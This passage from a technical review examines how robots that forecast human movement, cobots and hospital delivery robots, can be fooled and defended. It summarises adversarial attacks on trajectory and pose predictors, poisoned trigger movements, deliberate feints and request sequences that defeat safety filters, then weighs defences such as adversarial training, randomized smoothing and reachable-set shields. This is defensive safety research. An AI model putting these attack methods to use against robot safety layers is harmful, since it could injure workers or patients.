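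On a real UR10e arm with live camera tracking, the estimate of the person's movement sometimes lagged behind the actual movement. The predicted gap between the arm and the person fell below the permitted minimum while the arm was still moving towards them, and the arm needed time to brake and reverse. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger fixed allowance, *C*, to cover such errors, but this would restore some of the caution that the prediction was meant to remove.

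### If the robot touches someone

Some cobots are allowed to touch people if the force and pressure stay low enough. ISO 10218-2:2025 gives limits for 29 regions of the body, based on pain thresholds. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the standard distinguishes between a brief knock, after which the body part can recoil, and clamping, which traps it. The limits are in Annex M, which is non-binding guidance, but installers who rely on force limits must measure the forces and pressures.

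The limits are not meant for patients. The introduction to BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British edition, describes the people near the robot as working adults in places where the public has restricted access or none. According to ISO's page about the standard (2025), its scope excludes medical uses, healthcare, aids for physically impaired people, and hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access.

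There are good reasons not to borrow the limits for a ward anyway, although these are inferences from how the limits work and not measurements on patients:

- A limit based on pain works best for people who can feel the contact and pull away. A sedated patient may do neither.
- Fragile skin or weak bones may suffer damage from a force that a healthy worker would tolerate.
- A knock is brief only if the body part has room to recoil. An arm resting against a bed rail has none, so a knock could become clamping.
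- An unsteady patient may fall after a light touch, and the floor may do far more damage than the robot. The limits cover the contact, not the fall.

The standard walking speed may not suit such patients either. The approach speeds in the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 don't cover running, jumping or falling (ISO, 2010). A patient who stumbles could therefore reach the robot sooner than the calculation allows, even if the robot makes no forecast.

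In *HUMANISE*, Lopez-de-Ipina, Iradi and colleagues (2023) argue that factory cobots will have to adapt to an ageing workforce and to workers with illnesses, including anxiety. They tested their system on only one recorded laboratory task and two simulated variations of it.

### On a ward

The best-documented effect of false alarms in hospitals is a blocked corridor. Thomsen, Davidsen and colleagues explain in *Improving Throughput of Mobile Robots in Narrow Aisles* that ordinary navigation software often reacts too late to an oncoming person, so the robot makes an emergency stop in the middle of the hallway. These stops can have serious consequences in an emergency, and they report, citing the Danish broadcaster DR, that some hospitals have given up mobile robots because of them. The robots reacted to where people were, and forecasting where people would go was supposed to solve the problem.

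The team tested this fix in a busy university hallway. A robot drove back and forth between two points 24 m apart for two 20-minute periods on each of four days, one with its original software and one with forecasts of up to five seconds ahead. It stopped 42 times without forecasts and 35 times with them, although the hallway was busier during the runs with forecasts. All of the improvement came from the first day, when it stopped 19 times without forecasts and 7 times with them. Over the other three days, it stopped 23 times without forecasts and 28 times with them. Average journey times were almost identical, so the benefit of forecasts is uncertain even when nobody has tampered with them.

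At the original software's rate, a robot on a 240 m trip through equally busy corridors would stop about four times. A few extra stops of several seconds would hardly delay a medicine. A false forecast would matter more if it persisted, for example because an intruder had added to the data a nonexistent person who never moves out of the way. The robot might then wait until a member of staff noticed it, with the medicine locked inside and perhaps a bed unable to get past. A patient might also fall while stepping round the stationary robot. Both the long delay and the fall are inferences. People can cause similar delays by standing in the robot's way.

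A wrong forecast could also make a patient fall without the robot touching them. If the robot wrongly predicts that a patient will wait, it may set off just as they step forward, and someone with a walking frame may not be able to step back safely.

Forecasting also creates a risk to privacy, because the robot has to record how people move. Giansanti and Gulino (2021), in *The Cybersecurity and the Care Robots*, point out that care robots handle clinical and demographic data, and that an attack on one can cause psychological as well as physical harm. Their article is a viewpoint and doesn't test any robot. A recorded series of poses could also reveal a limp, a tremor or how often a patient gets up at night, even without a picture of the patient's face.

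An intruder who can alter a robot's pose data to cause a wrong forecast can probably read that data too. The TUG's flaws, for instance, gave intruders access to its camera as well as its controls. The damage depends largely on how long the robot keeps the data. Thumm and colleagues' predictor needs only the last two seconds of movement, so a robot could delete everything older, but a company that wants to retrain its model on its robots' recordings has a reason to keep much more.

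### On a production line

If a cobot fails to predict a worker's approach, its arm could hit the worker or trap them against a fixture. How badly the worker is hurt would depend on the arm's speed, the tool it holds and whether force limits still apply. An arm meant to keep its distance from people may move faster than one designed to touch them, so a collision with it could be more serious.

False alarms mainly reduce output. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) studied two working production cells in which a laser scanner stops the robot whenever someone enters a fixed zone. People just walking past also set off the scanner, and production time is lost each time the robot has to restart. A camera recorded where people walked over several shifts, and software used these records to recommend a better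 size for the zone. In one cell, it recommended reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

That gain came from changing a fixed zone, not from forecasting, but it gives an idea of how much unnecessary stops and slowdowns can reduce output. If false forecasts stopped an arm for five seconds every minute, the arm would lose about 8% of its working time. A competitor or a disgruntled worker could cause this loss without hurting anyone, and the stops might look like normal safety stops.

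The camera could not endanger anyone on its own, because a safety engineer reviewed each recommendation and the laser scanner kept working independently. Bajrami and colleagues say the companies would not have allowed the trial otherwise. The researchers could not persuade any other companies to take part, partly because of worries about data protection. A record of where workers stand throughout a shift could also show a manager which workers take long breaks.

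Frequent false alarms may eventually lead to injuries if they tempt people to weaken the protection. A supervisor who has seen the arm stop all morning when nobody was approaching may raise the threshold for stopping or keep the forecast from affecting when the arm stops. If the threshold stays high after the false alarms end, the arm may not stop in time when someone does approach. Bypassing safeguards is a familiar enough problem that the 2025 standard includes an annex with advice on preventing it at stations where people load and unload parts by hand. In a survey of German robot installers cited by Bajrami and colleagues, 75% said that safety standards limit what cobots can achieve, though this is not evidence that they bypass safeguards.

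## Can the forecasting model be made harder to fool?

Two methods have made forecasting models harder to fool in tests on recordings of pedestrians and cars. Developers can train the model on examples altered by an attack, or they can combine its forecasts for many noisy copies of the input. The second method can also give a mathematical limit on how far a small change in the measured movement can shift the forecast. It is unknown how well either method would protect a cobot that forecasts the movement of individual joints.

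### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training adds attacked movements to the training data, together with what the person really did next. In symbols, the developer solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,Y\big)$$

where θ is the set of model weights, δ the change to the measured movement *X*, ε the limit on that change, and *L* the error compared with the true future *Y*. The inner part looks for the change that does the most damage to the current model. The outer part then adjusts the weights so that the model forecasts correctly despite that change. Suppose that moving a nurse's last measured position 3 cm to the left makes the model predict that she will turn into a side room. In training, the model receives this altered path along with the information that she walked straight on. The two parts alternate, because each adjustment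 to the weights changes which attack works best.

Saadatnejad and colleagues retrained D-Pool, one of the pedestrian predictors they had attacked, on shifts calculated by the attack. They limited the shifts to 3 cm, compared with 20 cm in their main experiment. The attack made the model forecast a collision in 37.3% of cases before retraining and 14.7% afterwards. Retraining on random shifts hardly helped (36.1%), so the training has to use calculated ones. The average error without an attack rose only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.60 m. The comparison doesn't show how often larger shifts would fool the retrained model.

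Training against attacks can reduce accuracy on unaltered data much more for models that output several possible futures. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) retrained a predictor called AgentFormer on recorded city traffic. The table shows its average error in metres, using the best of five forecasts for each car. The "no attack" figures are for the models trained against shifts of up to 0.5 m.

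| Training | No attack | Shifts up to 0.5 m | Shifts up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 | 5.09 | 8.57 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.52 | 3.81 | 6.81 |
| RobustTraj (the team's method) | 1.91 | 2.73 | 2.86 |

Plain adversarial training works poorly here because AgentFormer uses random numbers to generate several possible futures. The randomness makes it hard to find the input change that would do the most damage, so the model trains on weak attacks. RobustTraj sets the random part to its most likely value while calculating the attack. It also keeps training on unaltered paths and adds simulated paths that a real car could drive.

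In tests on a smaller version of AgentFormer, the stronger practice attack provided most of the protection, cutting the error under attack from 5.44 to 3.88 m. The other measures reduced it only slightly further, to 3.69 m. They mainly restored accuracy when there was no attack, cutting that error from 2.61 to 2.14 m. Pedestrian predictors would need a different source of simulated paths, because people, unlike cars, can stop or turn on the spot.

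Cao and colleagues also connected the full model to a planner. In simulated driving under attack, the ordinary version led to ten collisions and the RobustTraj version to none.

A model trained against one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to another. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, tested this with attacks that push a car's forecast position sideways or forwards. Standard adversarial training against the sideways attack cut the sideways error from 1.58 to 0.59 m, but cut the forward error only from 3.59 to 3.01 m. Training against the forward attack reduced the forward error to 1.64 m. For a cobot, a forward error would mean a wrong approach speed, so a developer who trained the model only against sideways errors could leave the more dangerous weakness almost unchanged.

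Jiao and colleagues improved on this by also teaching the model to recognise what each car was doing, such as turning left or following another car closely. The average error under a general attack fell from 5.17 to 3.51 m, compared with 3.79 m for standard adversarial training. But the error without an attack rose by 22%, from 1.43 to 1.75 m.

More varied training data may help even if it includes no attacked examples. In *STEP* (2025), which compares car predictors, three of the four models deteriorated less under attack when their training data came from a larger and more diverse collection.

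Nobody seems to have published a comparable result for pose forecasting. There is no obvious technical obstacle, since the attack of Duan and colleagues already produces the altered movements. But that attack takes 50 steps per example, and each step requires roughly as much computing as an ordinary training step, so a developer would probably start with a shorter attack, like the two-step one in RobustTraj.

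### Smoothing a forecast with noise

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because an attacker may find a change that the developer's practice attacks missed. Randomized smoothing can give one without retraining the model. For a path forecast, it works as follows:

1. Take the person's measured path, such as their last nine positions.
2. Make 100 copies and add random noise to every coordinate. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
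3. Pass each copy through a denoiser, a filter that removes some of the noise. (This step is optional.)
4. Run the forecasting model on every copy.
5. For each future moment, sort the 100 forecasts of each coordinate and use the middle value, the median, as the final forecast.
6. Read the limits on that forecast from the same sorted list.

The limits in step 6 come from this formula:

$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(X)\;\le\;\tilde f(X+r)\;\le\;q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(X)\qquad\text{whenever }\lVert r\rVert_2\le R$$

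Here *f̃* is the smoothed forecast, *r* is the attacker's change, and *R* is the largest change the guarantee covers. *q<sub>p</sub>* is the value that a share *p* of the noisy forecasts fall below, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.

For example, suppose *R* is 10 cm and σ is 16 cm. Φ(0.625) is about 0.73, so the limits are roughly the 27th and 73rd values in the sorted list. If those values lie 40 cm on either side of the median, a change of up to 10 cm can move this coordinate of the forecast by at most 40 cm.

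This works because an attacker who shifts the path also shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the shifted cloud still overlaps heavily with the original. The overlap limits how far the median can move along the list. More noise increases the overlap and brings the limits closer together. At a σ of 40 cm, they are about the 40th and 60th values, but that much noise also hides where the person was going, which makes the forecast less accurate.

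The mean can replace the median in step 5, but its limits are usually wider because a few extreme forecasts can shift it a long way. The calculation also requires a fixed range for the forecasts. If that range is 10 m wide and the mean lies in the middle, the mean can move by up to 2.3 m with the same *R* and σ.

### What the guarantee is worth for pedestrians

In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) applied this method to three pedestrian predictors, using recordings of people in crowded places. They set *R* to 10 cm and used 100 noisy copies. The table shows errors in metres at the end of the 4.8-second forecast. "Worst case" is the distance from the person's true position to the farthest point within the limits. The last column shows how often another person was within those limits.

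| Model | Error without smoothing | Error with smoothing | Worst case | Possible collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 | 57% |

Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly, but the limits are wide. The smoothed forecasts contained collisions in 9% to 11% of cases. A delivery robot that treated everything within the limits as occupied would predict possible collisions about five times as often and might spend much of its time waiting.

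The denoiser narrowed the limits. Bahari and colleagues used a Wiener filter, a standard statistical method for separating a signal from noise, which reduced the noise from 24 cm to 16 cm. For EqMotion with a final error of 1.2 m, the limits extended 0.78 m from the forecast with the filter and 1.20 m without it.

The guarantee's 10 cm limit, *R*, applies to the whole path rather than to each position. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, so if an attacker moves all nine positions equally, the guarantee holds only for shifts of up to 3.3 cm each. The attack of Saadatnejad and colleagues moved D-Pool's positions by 4.2 cm on average, a total change of at least 12.6 cm, so a typical attack of that kind would be outside the guarantee.

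The limits are also estimates from 100 random forecasts. In the example above, the true limit could easily be four or five places further along the sorted list than the 73rd value. Bahari and colleagues criticise an earlier method for offering only a probabilistic guarantee, but their published code does not account for this sampling error. A manufacturer could correct for it by choosing values further from the median or using more copies.

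These figures cover changes to one person's path. When Bahari and colleagues allowed for changes to everyone's path, the distance to the edge of the limits rose from 0.99 to 1.21 m at the same accuracy. An intruder who can edit the tracking data could change everyone's recorded path, but a single bystander can't.

### Smoothing under attack

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested how much smoothing helps during an attack, but did not calculate guarantees, in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*. They attacked two models that forecast car movement, using left turns from a driving simulator (L-GAP) and recordings of German roundabouts (rounD). The attack altered the car's acceleration and steering so that a real car could follow the resulting path. The defence averaged the model's forecasts for 20 noisy copies of the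 input, with noise added either to the measured positions or to the car's acceleration and steering.

The table gives average errors in metres for the noise setting that helped each model most consistently. The attack could move each position by up to 0.5 m.

| Model and recordings | Noise added to | No attack, plain | No attack, smoothed | Attack, plain | Attack, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
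| Trajectron++, L-GAP | Positions | 0.473 | 0.471 | 0.844 | 0.833 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Positions | 0.116 | 0.341 | 5.562 | 1.610 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | Steering and acceleration | 1.169 | 1.164 | 2.262 | 1.558 |
| ADAPT, rounD | Steering and acceleration | 0.537 | 0.494 | 0.654 | 0.552 |

Smoothing reduced the error under attack in every row, but by just 1% for Trajectron++ on L-GAP. Without an attack, it nearly tripled the error of Trajectron++ on rounD, contrary to the abstract's claim that accuracy does not suffer. Even with the best setting, the error was 0.300 m, compared with 0.116 m for the plain model.

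Adding noise during training as well helped Trajectron++ further. With noise on steering and acceleration, its error on rounD under the same attack fell to 0.538 m. But strong noise of the same type, used only after training, raised the error under a 0.25 m attack from 4.989 m with no defence to 10.604 m. A manufacturer would therefore have to test the settings for each model.

The paper doesn't specify whether the attacker knew about the smoothing. If the attack targeted only the unsmoothed model, an attacker who averaged over noisy copies while calculating the changes might do more damage than these figures show.

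### How much movement a certificate covers

In *TrajRS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) reverse the calculation. They first decide how large a forecast error is acceptable, then calculate how much the input can change without the smoothed model exceeding that error. They tested four pedestrian predictors on recordings from streets, a hotel entrance and a university campus. In the street and hotel recordings, a forecast counted as safe if its average error over 4.8 seconds was no more than 2 m.

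The theorem gives the tolerable change, called the certified radius, as

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$$

where *<u>p</u>* is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that produce a safe forecast. Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts that share into a position on the bell curve. If 84% of the copies are safe and σ is 0.3 m, the position is 1 and the radius is 0.3 m.

In one test with a σ of 0.3 m, Zhang, Jin and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies of a recording from the hotel scene. Even if all 1,000 are safe, the true share could be slightly below 100%. With a cautious estimate of 99.24%, the calculation is

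$$R=0.3\times 2.43\approx 0.73\text{ m}$$

This matches the radius reported for Trajectron++ and MID. The other two models, AgentFormer and MemoNet, got no certificate until the team accepted average errors of 3 m.

Each person's path has eight measured positions, so a radius of 73 cm allows a shift of about 26 cm at every position (73/√8), more than the 20 cm allowed in the attack by Saadatnejad and colleagues. However, the radius applies to everyone in the scene combined. If an intruder alters ten people's paths equally, the allowance is only 8 cm per position.

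An attacker could also use the whole allowance on one position, which shows why a large radius isn't always desirable. Suppose a model has this certificate for a nurse walking straight ahead at 1.4 metres per second. The recordings contain a position every 0.4 seconds, so she covers 56 cm between measurements. If she instead stops for the last interval, only her final position changes, by 56 cm. The certificate covers this change, so most of the noisy forecasts must stay within an average of 2 m of the path she would have taken if she had kept walking. But if she remains where she stopped, that path is wrong by an average of 4.2 m over the next 4.8 seconds. The certificate therefore guarantees that most of the forecasts are wrong by an average of at least 2.2 m.

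A single position measurement isn't enough to determine whether an intruder has altered the data or the nurse has changed her mind. Any method that makes the model less sensitive to small changes will also make it slower to respond to real ones. Smoothing the data can't protect against a feint, because the person really does make the measured movement.

Smoothing doesn't repair a poisoned model either. If a worker's trigger movement makes the model falsely predict that they will step back, all the noisy copies of that movement may give the same forecast, with narrow limits that make it look reliable. The noise might disrupt a trigger that has to match the training data closely, but none of these smoothing studies tested that.

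A robot also can't calculate a TrajRS certificate while it works, because deciding whether a forecast is safe requires the person's true future path. The certificate is useful for comparing models on recordings before installation. The limits in step 6 of the median method don't require the true path, so a robot could calculate them live.

### Speed, and the problem with poses

Bahari and colleagues report that smoothing EqMotion with 100 copies took less than 0.1 seconds per path on one high-end graphics card. This may be fast enough for a delivery robot, since these predictors work with positions 0.4 seconds apart. Forecasting the paths of a corridor full of people would take longer unless the computer can process the paths together.

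Smoothing looks too slow for a cobot like Thumm and colleagues', which receives a new image every 40 ms and already takes a median of 66 ms to process one. If smoothing added the full 0.1 seconds, a hand could move another 20 cm before the arm reacted. Pose predictors may run faster or slower than EqMotion. Using 20 copies instead of 100 would take less time but make the estimate of the limits less reliable.

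The noise is a bigger difficulty. A path has 18 coordinates, while that cobot's predictor takes 1,950. A total change of 10 cm, spread evenly over its 650 joint positions, moves each joint by only 4 mm. A guarantee against even this change would require noise similar to that in the pedestrian tests, at least 8 cm on every coordinate. A walking person's path is still recognisable with that much noise, but if a hand or elbow position jumps by 8 cm from frame to frame, most of the information about the arm's movement is lost. The denoiser would have to remove most of this noise, and none of these studies tested one on poses.

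### Rejecting impossible movements

A simpler defence is to check the measured movement before it reaches the model. A forearm doesn't change length, and a person can't jump a metre sideways in 40 ms. Software can reject measurements that break these physical limits, which should catch crude tampering and many ordinary tracking failures, such as when the tracker confuses two people.

Small changes are harder to catch because the checks have to tolerate normal measurement errors. Acceleration is particularly sensitive. At 25 frames a second, if a wrist's measured position alternates between 3.3 mm too far left and 3.3 mm too far right, its calculated acceleration is wrong by

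$$\frac{4\times 0.0033\text{ m}}{(0.04\text{ s})^2}\approx 8\text{ m/s}^2$$

This is almost the acceleration of a falling object. Natural jitter of a few millimetres has a similar effect, so a limit strict enough to block the attack would also reject many genuine movements.

Attackers can also design changes to pass the checks, as Duan and colleagues did by penalizing unnatural movement. *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (2022) attacks software that names activities. It alters joint angles and then calculates the joint positions from them, which should leave every bone at its original length. In *AdvDO* (2022), Cao, Xiao and colleagues similarly used a model of how a car moves to generate altered paths for cars, and still raised forecast errors by more than 50%.

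A robot could instead smooth out suspicious movements by removing jitter from the measured path. Zhang and colleagues, who attacked models that predict car movements, replaced each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours. This does not change the newest position, which has no later neighbour. But Saadatnejad and colleagues found that pedestrian predictors rely most on the newest position, and that their own attack tends to change the latest positions most.

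Zhang and colleagues also trained a detector on normal paths and randomly altered ones. When Cao and colleagues combined this detector with smoothing to protect AgentFormer, the error under a 0.5 m attack fell only from 5.09 to 4.45 m, and the error without an attack rose from 1.86 to 2.08 m.

Such results may still be too optimistic if the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Saadatnejad and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each path before passing it to D-Pool, which reduced the share of forecasts with a collision from 88.0% to 61.6%. When they included this smoothing in the attack's calculations, the share rose to 72.0%. Smoothing made the attack harder, since the attacker could use only smooth changes, but it failed in most cases.

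The robot also needs a safe response when a pose fails a check. A worker half hidden behind a trolley can appear to have an impossible skeleton without any attack. If the robot discards that pose, it loses track of a real person. If it stops every time a pose fails, anyone who learns how to confuse the tracker can stop it at will.

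## How can the robot stay safe when its forecast is wrong?

A robot can stay safe despite a wrong forecast if its protection against hitting people doesn't depend on that forecast. The planner uses the forecast to choose an efficient movement. A separate safety layer checks that movement against measurements and cautious assumptions, and overrides it if necessary.

Suppose an intruder makes a cobot predict that a worker is about to withdraw their hand. The planner sends the arm towards the space the hand should soon leave. The safety layer does not use the prediction. It calculates that the hand could still be in the way and stops the arm, so the attack delays the work by a few seconds.

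Some robots don't keep the forecast separate from the safety layer. The camera-guided cobot that Thumm, Frei and colleagues built in 2026 also uses its forecast to decide how much space the safety layer keeps free, so a false forecast can delay a stop. Every safety layer also depends on assumptions about the person or the sensors, which an attacker would try to break.

### Allowing for every possible movement

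The most cautious kind of safety layer uses no forecast. It calculates a reachable set, which contains every place that a body part could get to in a given time. In simplified form, this is a ball around the measured position with radius

$$r(t)=\delta+v_{\max}\,(\Delta t+t)$$

where δ is the largest possible measurement error, Δ*t* the sensor's delay and *v*<sub>max</sub> the fastest the body part can move. With an error of 3 cm, a delay of 0.05 seconds and a top speed of 1.6 metres per second, a hand could be anywhere within 75 cm after 0.4 seconds. The ball includes places where the hand is very unlikely to go, such as through the worker's own shoulder.

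*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) uses such sets to build a shield for a robot arm that learns by trial and error. Like the 2026 cobot's safety layer, the shield approves a movement only if it has also checked a way to stop, so an arm that starts from a standstill always has a safe way to stop. But this shield uses no forecast. The arm must be able to stop before the person could reach it, whichever way they move. Thumm and Althoff demonstrated the shield in simulation with recorded human movement.

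Stopping whenever contact is possible wastes a lot of time. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes SARA shield, which lets the arm keep moving if any contact would be too weak to injure. SARA shield also checks whether the arm could trap the person against a table or between its own links. When a sharp-edged tool could hit a hand, the energy limit is 0.375 joules if the hand can recoil and 0.02 joules if it can't. For the effective mass of 4.3 kg in one test, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.42 and 0.10 metres per second.

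To compare safety methods, the team recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws beside a stationary arm. They then simulated how much of its path the arm would have covered under each method, compared with an arm that had no safety layer. The table shows the results for a blunt tool.

| Safety method | Share of path covered |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
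| Always stay below 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last safe moment, using reachable sets | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

On a physical arm with people working beside it, SARA shield achieved 93.7% and the last-moment stop achieved 55.9%. The team also drove the arm into a force sensor and a pendulum, and no measurement exceeded the limits. They entered the person's position by hand in the force tests, so the tests checked the limits on contact but not the sensing.

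A reachable set covers everywhere a person could move within an assumed speed limit, so a feint can't defeat it unless the person exceeds that limit. SARA shield assumes that no body part approaches at more than 1.6 metres per second and that people don't actively move into a painful contact. Someone who lunges at the robot's arm may break both assumptions. The hand recordings used in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* include a peak of 7.4 metres per second, although that may be a tracking error.

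The other weak point is the measured position. SARA shield assumes that the sensor's error and delay stay within a limit, which the team ensured by using a motion-tracking system. If an intruder shifts the person's measured position by half a metre, or deletes the person from the data, that assumption fails and the mathematical proof no longer applies.

### Forecasts that widen when they fail

A robot can also use a forecast while keeping track of how well it is working. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from the same kind of rule as in the feint with the parts rack and the tool trolley, where β sets how strongly a detour counts against a destination. They treat β as the robot's confidence in its model and update it after every movement:

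$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta)=\frac{P(u\mid\beta)\,b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'}P(u\mid\beta')\,b(\beta')}$$

Here *b*(β) is the probability the robot gives to each value of β, and *P*(*u* | β) is the probability of the observed movement *u* given that value. If a nurse walks straight to a known destination, high values of β gain probability and the forecast narrows to a thin path. Low values gain probability if she wanders, and the forecast spreads out in all directions, so the robot has to leave her more room.

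The team recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter (a small drone) that had to cross the same room. When people walked round a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive version usually kept further away from them than two versions with fixed confidence, and arrived sooner. When people headed for an unknown destination, all three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster. The team also flew a real drone around a person as a demonstration. The recorded walkers couldn't react to the simulated drone or try to fool it.

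The planner aims to keep the probability of a collision below 1% at each check, so the method's guarantee is only probabilistic. To save time, it estimates the risk of a whole path from the riskiest single moment, which Fisac and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. For example, a path with ten moments of 0.9% risk each would pass the check, but its combined risk would be 8.6% if those risks were independent. In practice they are related, because a person's position changes gradually, and the drone also keeps replanning.

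A person can deliberately exploit the confidence estimate by moving predictably and then changing direction. Suppose the robot considers only two values of β, 10 and 0.05 per metre, and initially gives them equal probability. The person takes 25 cm steps and can go forwards, backwards or to either side. Three steps straight towards a distant known destination raise the robot's confidence in its model (β = 10) to 97%. If the person then moves sideways, confidence falls to 92% after one step, 75% after two and 46% after three. At normal walking speed, the robot would rely on the wrong forecast for about half a second. The real system also gives old observations less weight, so it should react somewhat faster.

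Updating the forecast more often reduces part of this delay, though it can't reveal a turn before the person makes it. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) simulate many possible futures in parallel on a graphics card. This gives 125 forecasts a second, about 300 times as fast as an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. They report real-world tests in which a robot moved among several people. However, one of their planners heavily penalizes paths with a collision risk of 10% or more but doesn't forbid them.

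Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts a boundary around a forecast without any model of the person's goals. The developer runs the predictor on, say, 999 new recordings and sorts the errors by size. If the 990th smallest error is 21 cm, a sphere with a 21 cm radius around the next forecast has at least a 99% chance of containing the person's true position. The method also works with a less accurate predictor, but the sphere is larger.

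The 99% guarantee holds only if the next movement comes from the same mixture of people and behaviour as the recordings. It doesn't cover someone who moves in a way meant to mislead the robot. Even with ordinary users, the 99% is an average over all movements. At 25 forecasts a second, a 1% miss rate allows one miss every four seconds on average, and the misses may cluster in unusual moments, such as when a worker stumbles.

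### Limiting how fast the gap may shrink

A control barrier function sets a condition that every motor command has to meet. For a robot that must stay at least *d*<sub>min</sub> from a person, the condition can be

$$\dot d\ge-\alpha\,(d-d_{\min})$$

where *d* is the current gap, *ḋ* is how fast it is growing, and α controls how early the robot must slow down. With a minimum of 0.3 m and an α of 2 per second, the gap may shrink at up to 1 metre per second when it is 0.8 m, but only at 0.2 metres per second when it is 0.4 m. At 0.3 m it may not shrink at all. The safety filter chooses the command closest to the planned one that meets this condition, so the arm slows smoothly instead of braking suddenly.

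The plain version responds only to where the person is now. A predictive version also applies the condition to the forecast positions, but trusts them completely. *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* adds a margin that depends on how unsure the forecasting network is:

$$d_{\text{required}}=d_{\min}+\min(\gamma\sigma,\;d_{\min})$$

Here σ is the network's estimate of its own error along the line between hand and robot, and γ sets how much that estimate counts. A γ of 5 gave the best results.

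The team compared the three versions on a JAKA arm. In the first experiment, a second robot, a UR5e, jerked a wooden hand upwards at up to 1 metre per second while the JAKA arm swept back and forth above it. Each version had five runs. In the second experiment, one operator imitated the hand's movement during a handover, in three runs. A violation means the robot came more than 1 cm closer than the filter allowed.

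| Filter | Violations per run, wooden hand | Violations per run, operator | Average depth, operator | Time per run, operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 43.0 | 94.3 | 2.3 cm | 5.8 s |
| Predictive | 13.3 | 34.3 | 3.6 cm | 5.7 s |
| Uncertainty-aware | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 cm | 5.3 s |

The uncertainty-aware filter was much safer and no slower. A run lasted less than six seconds, so the 94 violations are probably individual measurements rather than separate intrusions. The wider margin seems to account for most of the improvement, since removing that margin raised violations with the wooden hand to 7.0 per run.

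However, the plain filter may have been an unusually weak baseline. In the tests with the wooden hand, all versions used an α of 125 per second, so the plain filter began to slow an arm approaching at 1 metre per second only when the arm was within 8 mm of the limit. A lower α would have made the filter intervene earlier.

Even the best version doesn't strictly guarantee a minimum distance. When the filter can't find a command that meets all its conditions, it may break them at a penalty. The extra margin is also capped at *d*<sub>min</sub>, however uncertain the forecast is.

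The team didn't test anyone who was trying to fool the robot, and the operator followed a prescribed movement. On ordinary recordings, the network's uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate, with its 99% ranges containing 97.6% of the true positions one second ahead. But a person who reaches calmly and then reverses may look highly predictable until the last moment, which would keep the margin small when the robot needs a larger one. The condition on the current position would still apply, but it would take effect later.

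### When legitimate requests defeat the filter

A barrier function works only if the robot can carry out the command it requires. In the example with an α of 2, if the gap is 0.4 m and the person approaches at 1 m/s, the arm must retreat at 0.8 m/s. It may be unable to retreat that fast if its elbow is nearly straight or there is a wall behind it.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Not an Accident* that a user can make a humanoid robot's existing task unsafe through ordinary requests. The attack adds another task before the existing one. The robot can do either task safely from its starting position, but finishing the added task leaves its arms in a posture or on a course from which the original task leads to a collision or leaves the robot stuck. In their hospital example, a visitor asks a robot delivering medication to fetch a glass of water as well.

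The safety filter can fail in two ways. If it requires too gentle a correction, the arm's momentum carries it into the obstacle while the filter is still turning it away. If it requires too strong a correction, the motors can't execute any command that would satisfy it. In one case, making the filter stricter blocked the attack at first, but beyond a certain setting the attack succeeded again. Because the filters choose only the next command, they can choose one that works now but leaves no workable command a moment later.

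The team tested seven filters: a control barrier function, two related methods called the Safe Set Algorithm and the Sublevel Safe Set Algorithm, and four variants that can relax their conditions when those conditions conflict. In simulations with one obstacle, they found a working attack against every filter. They then repeated one randomly chosen attack per filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid, using only its upper body and a stationary obstacle, and reported the same kind of failure each time.

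These results show that the weakness exists, but not how common it is. In the one-obstacle simulations, the researchers chose the obstacle's position as well as the extra task, which a hospital visitor usually can't do. They also assumed that the attacker knows the filter's settings, the surroundings and the robot's next task, and can rehearse on a copy. The attacker doesn't need a clever search method, though. In a larger test on scenarios already known to be vulnerable, random guessing produced a successful attack in 35% of attempts, compared with 65.5% for the team's own search tool. (The paper gives the number of scenarios as 35 in some places and 40 in others, and the abstract's claim of "three times as many attacks" doesn't match the ratio of 1.86 in the results.)

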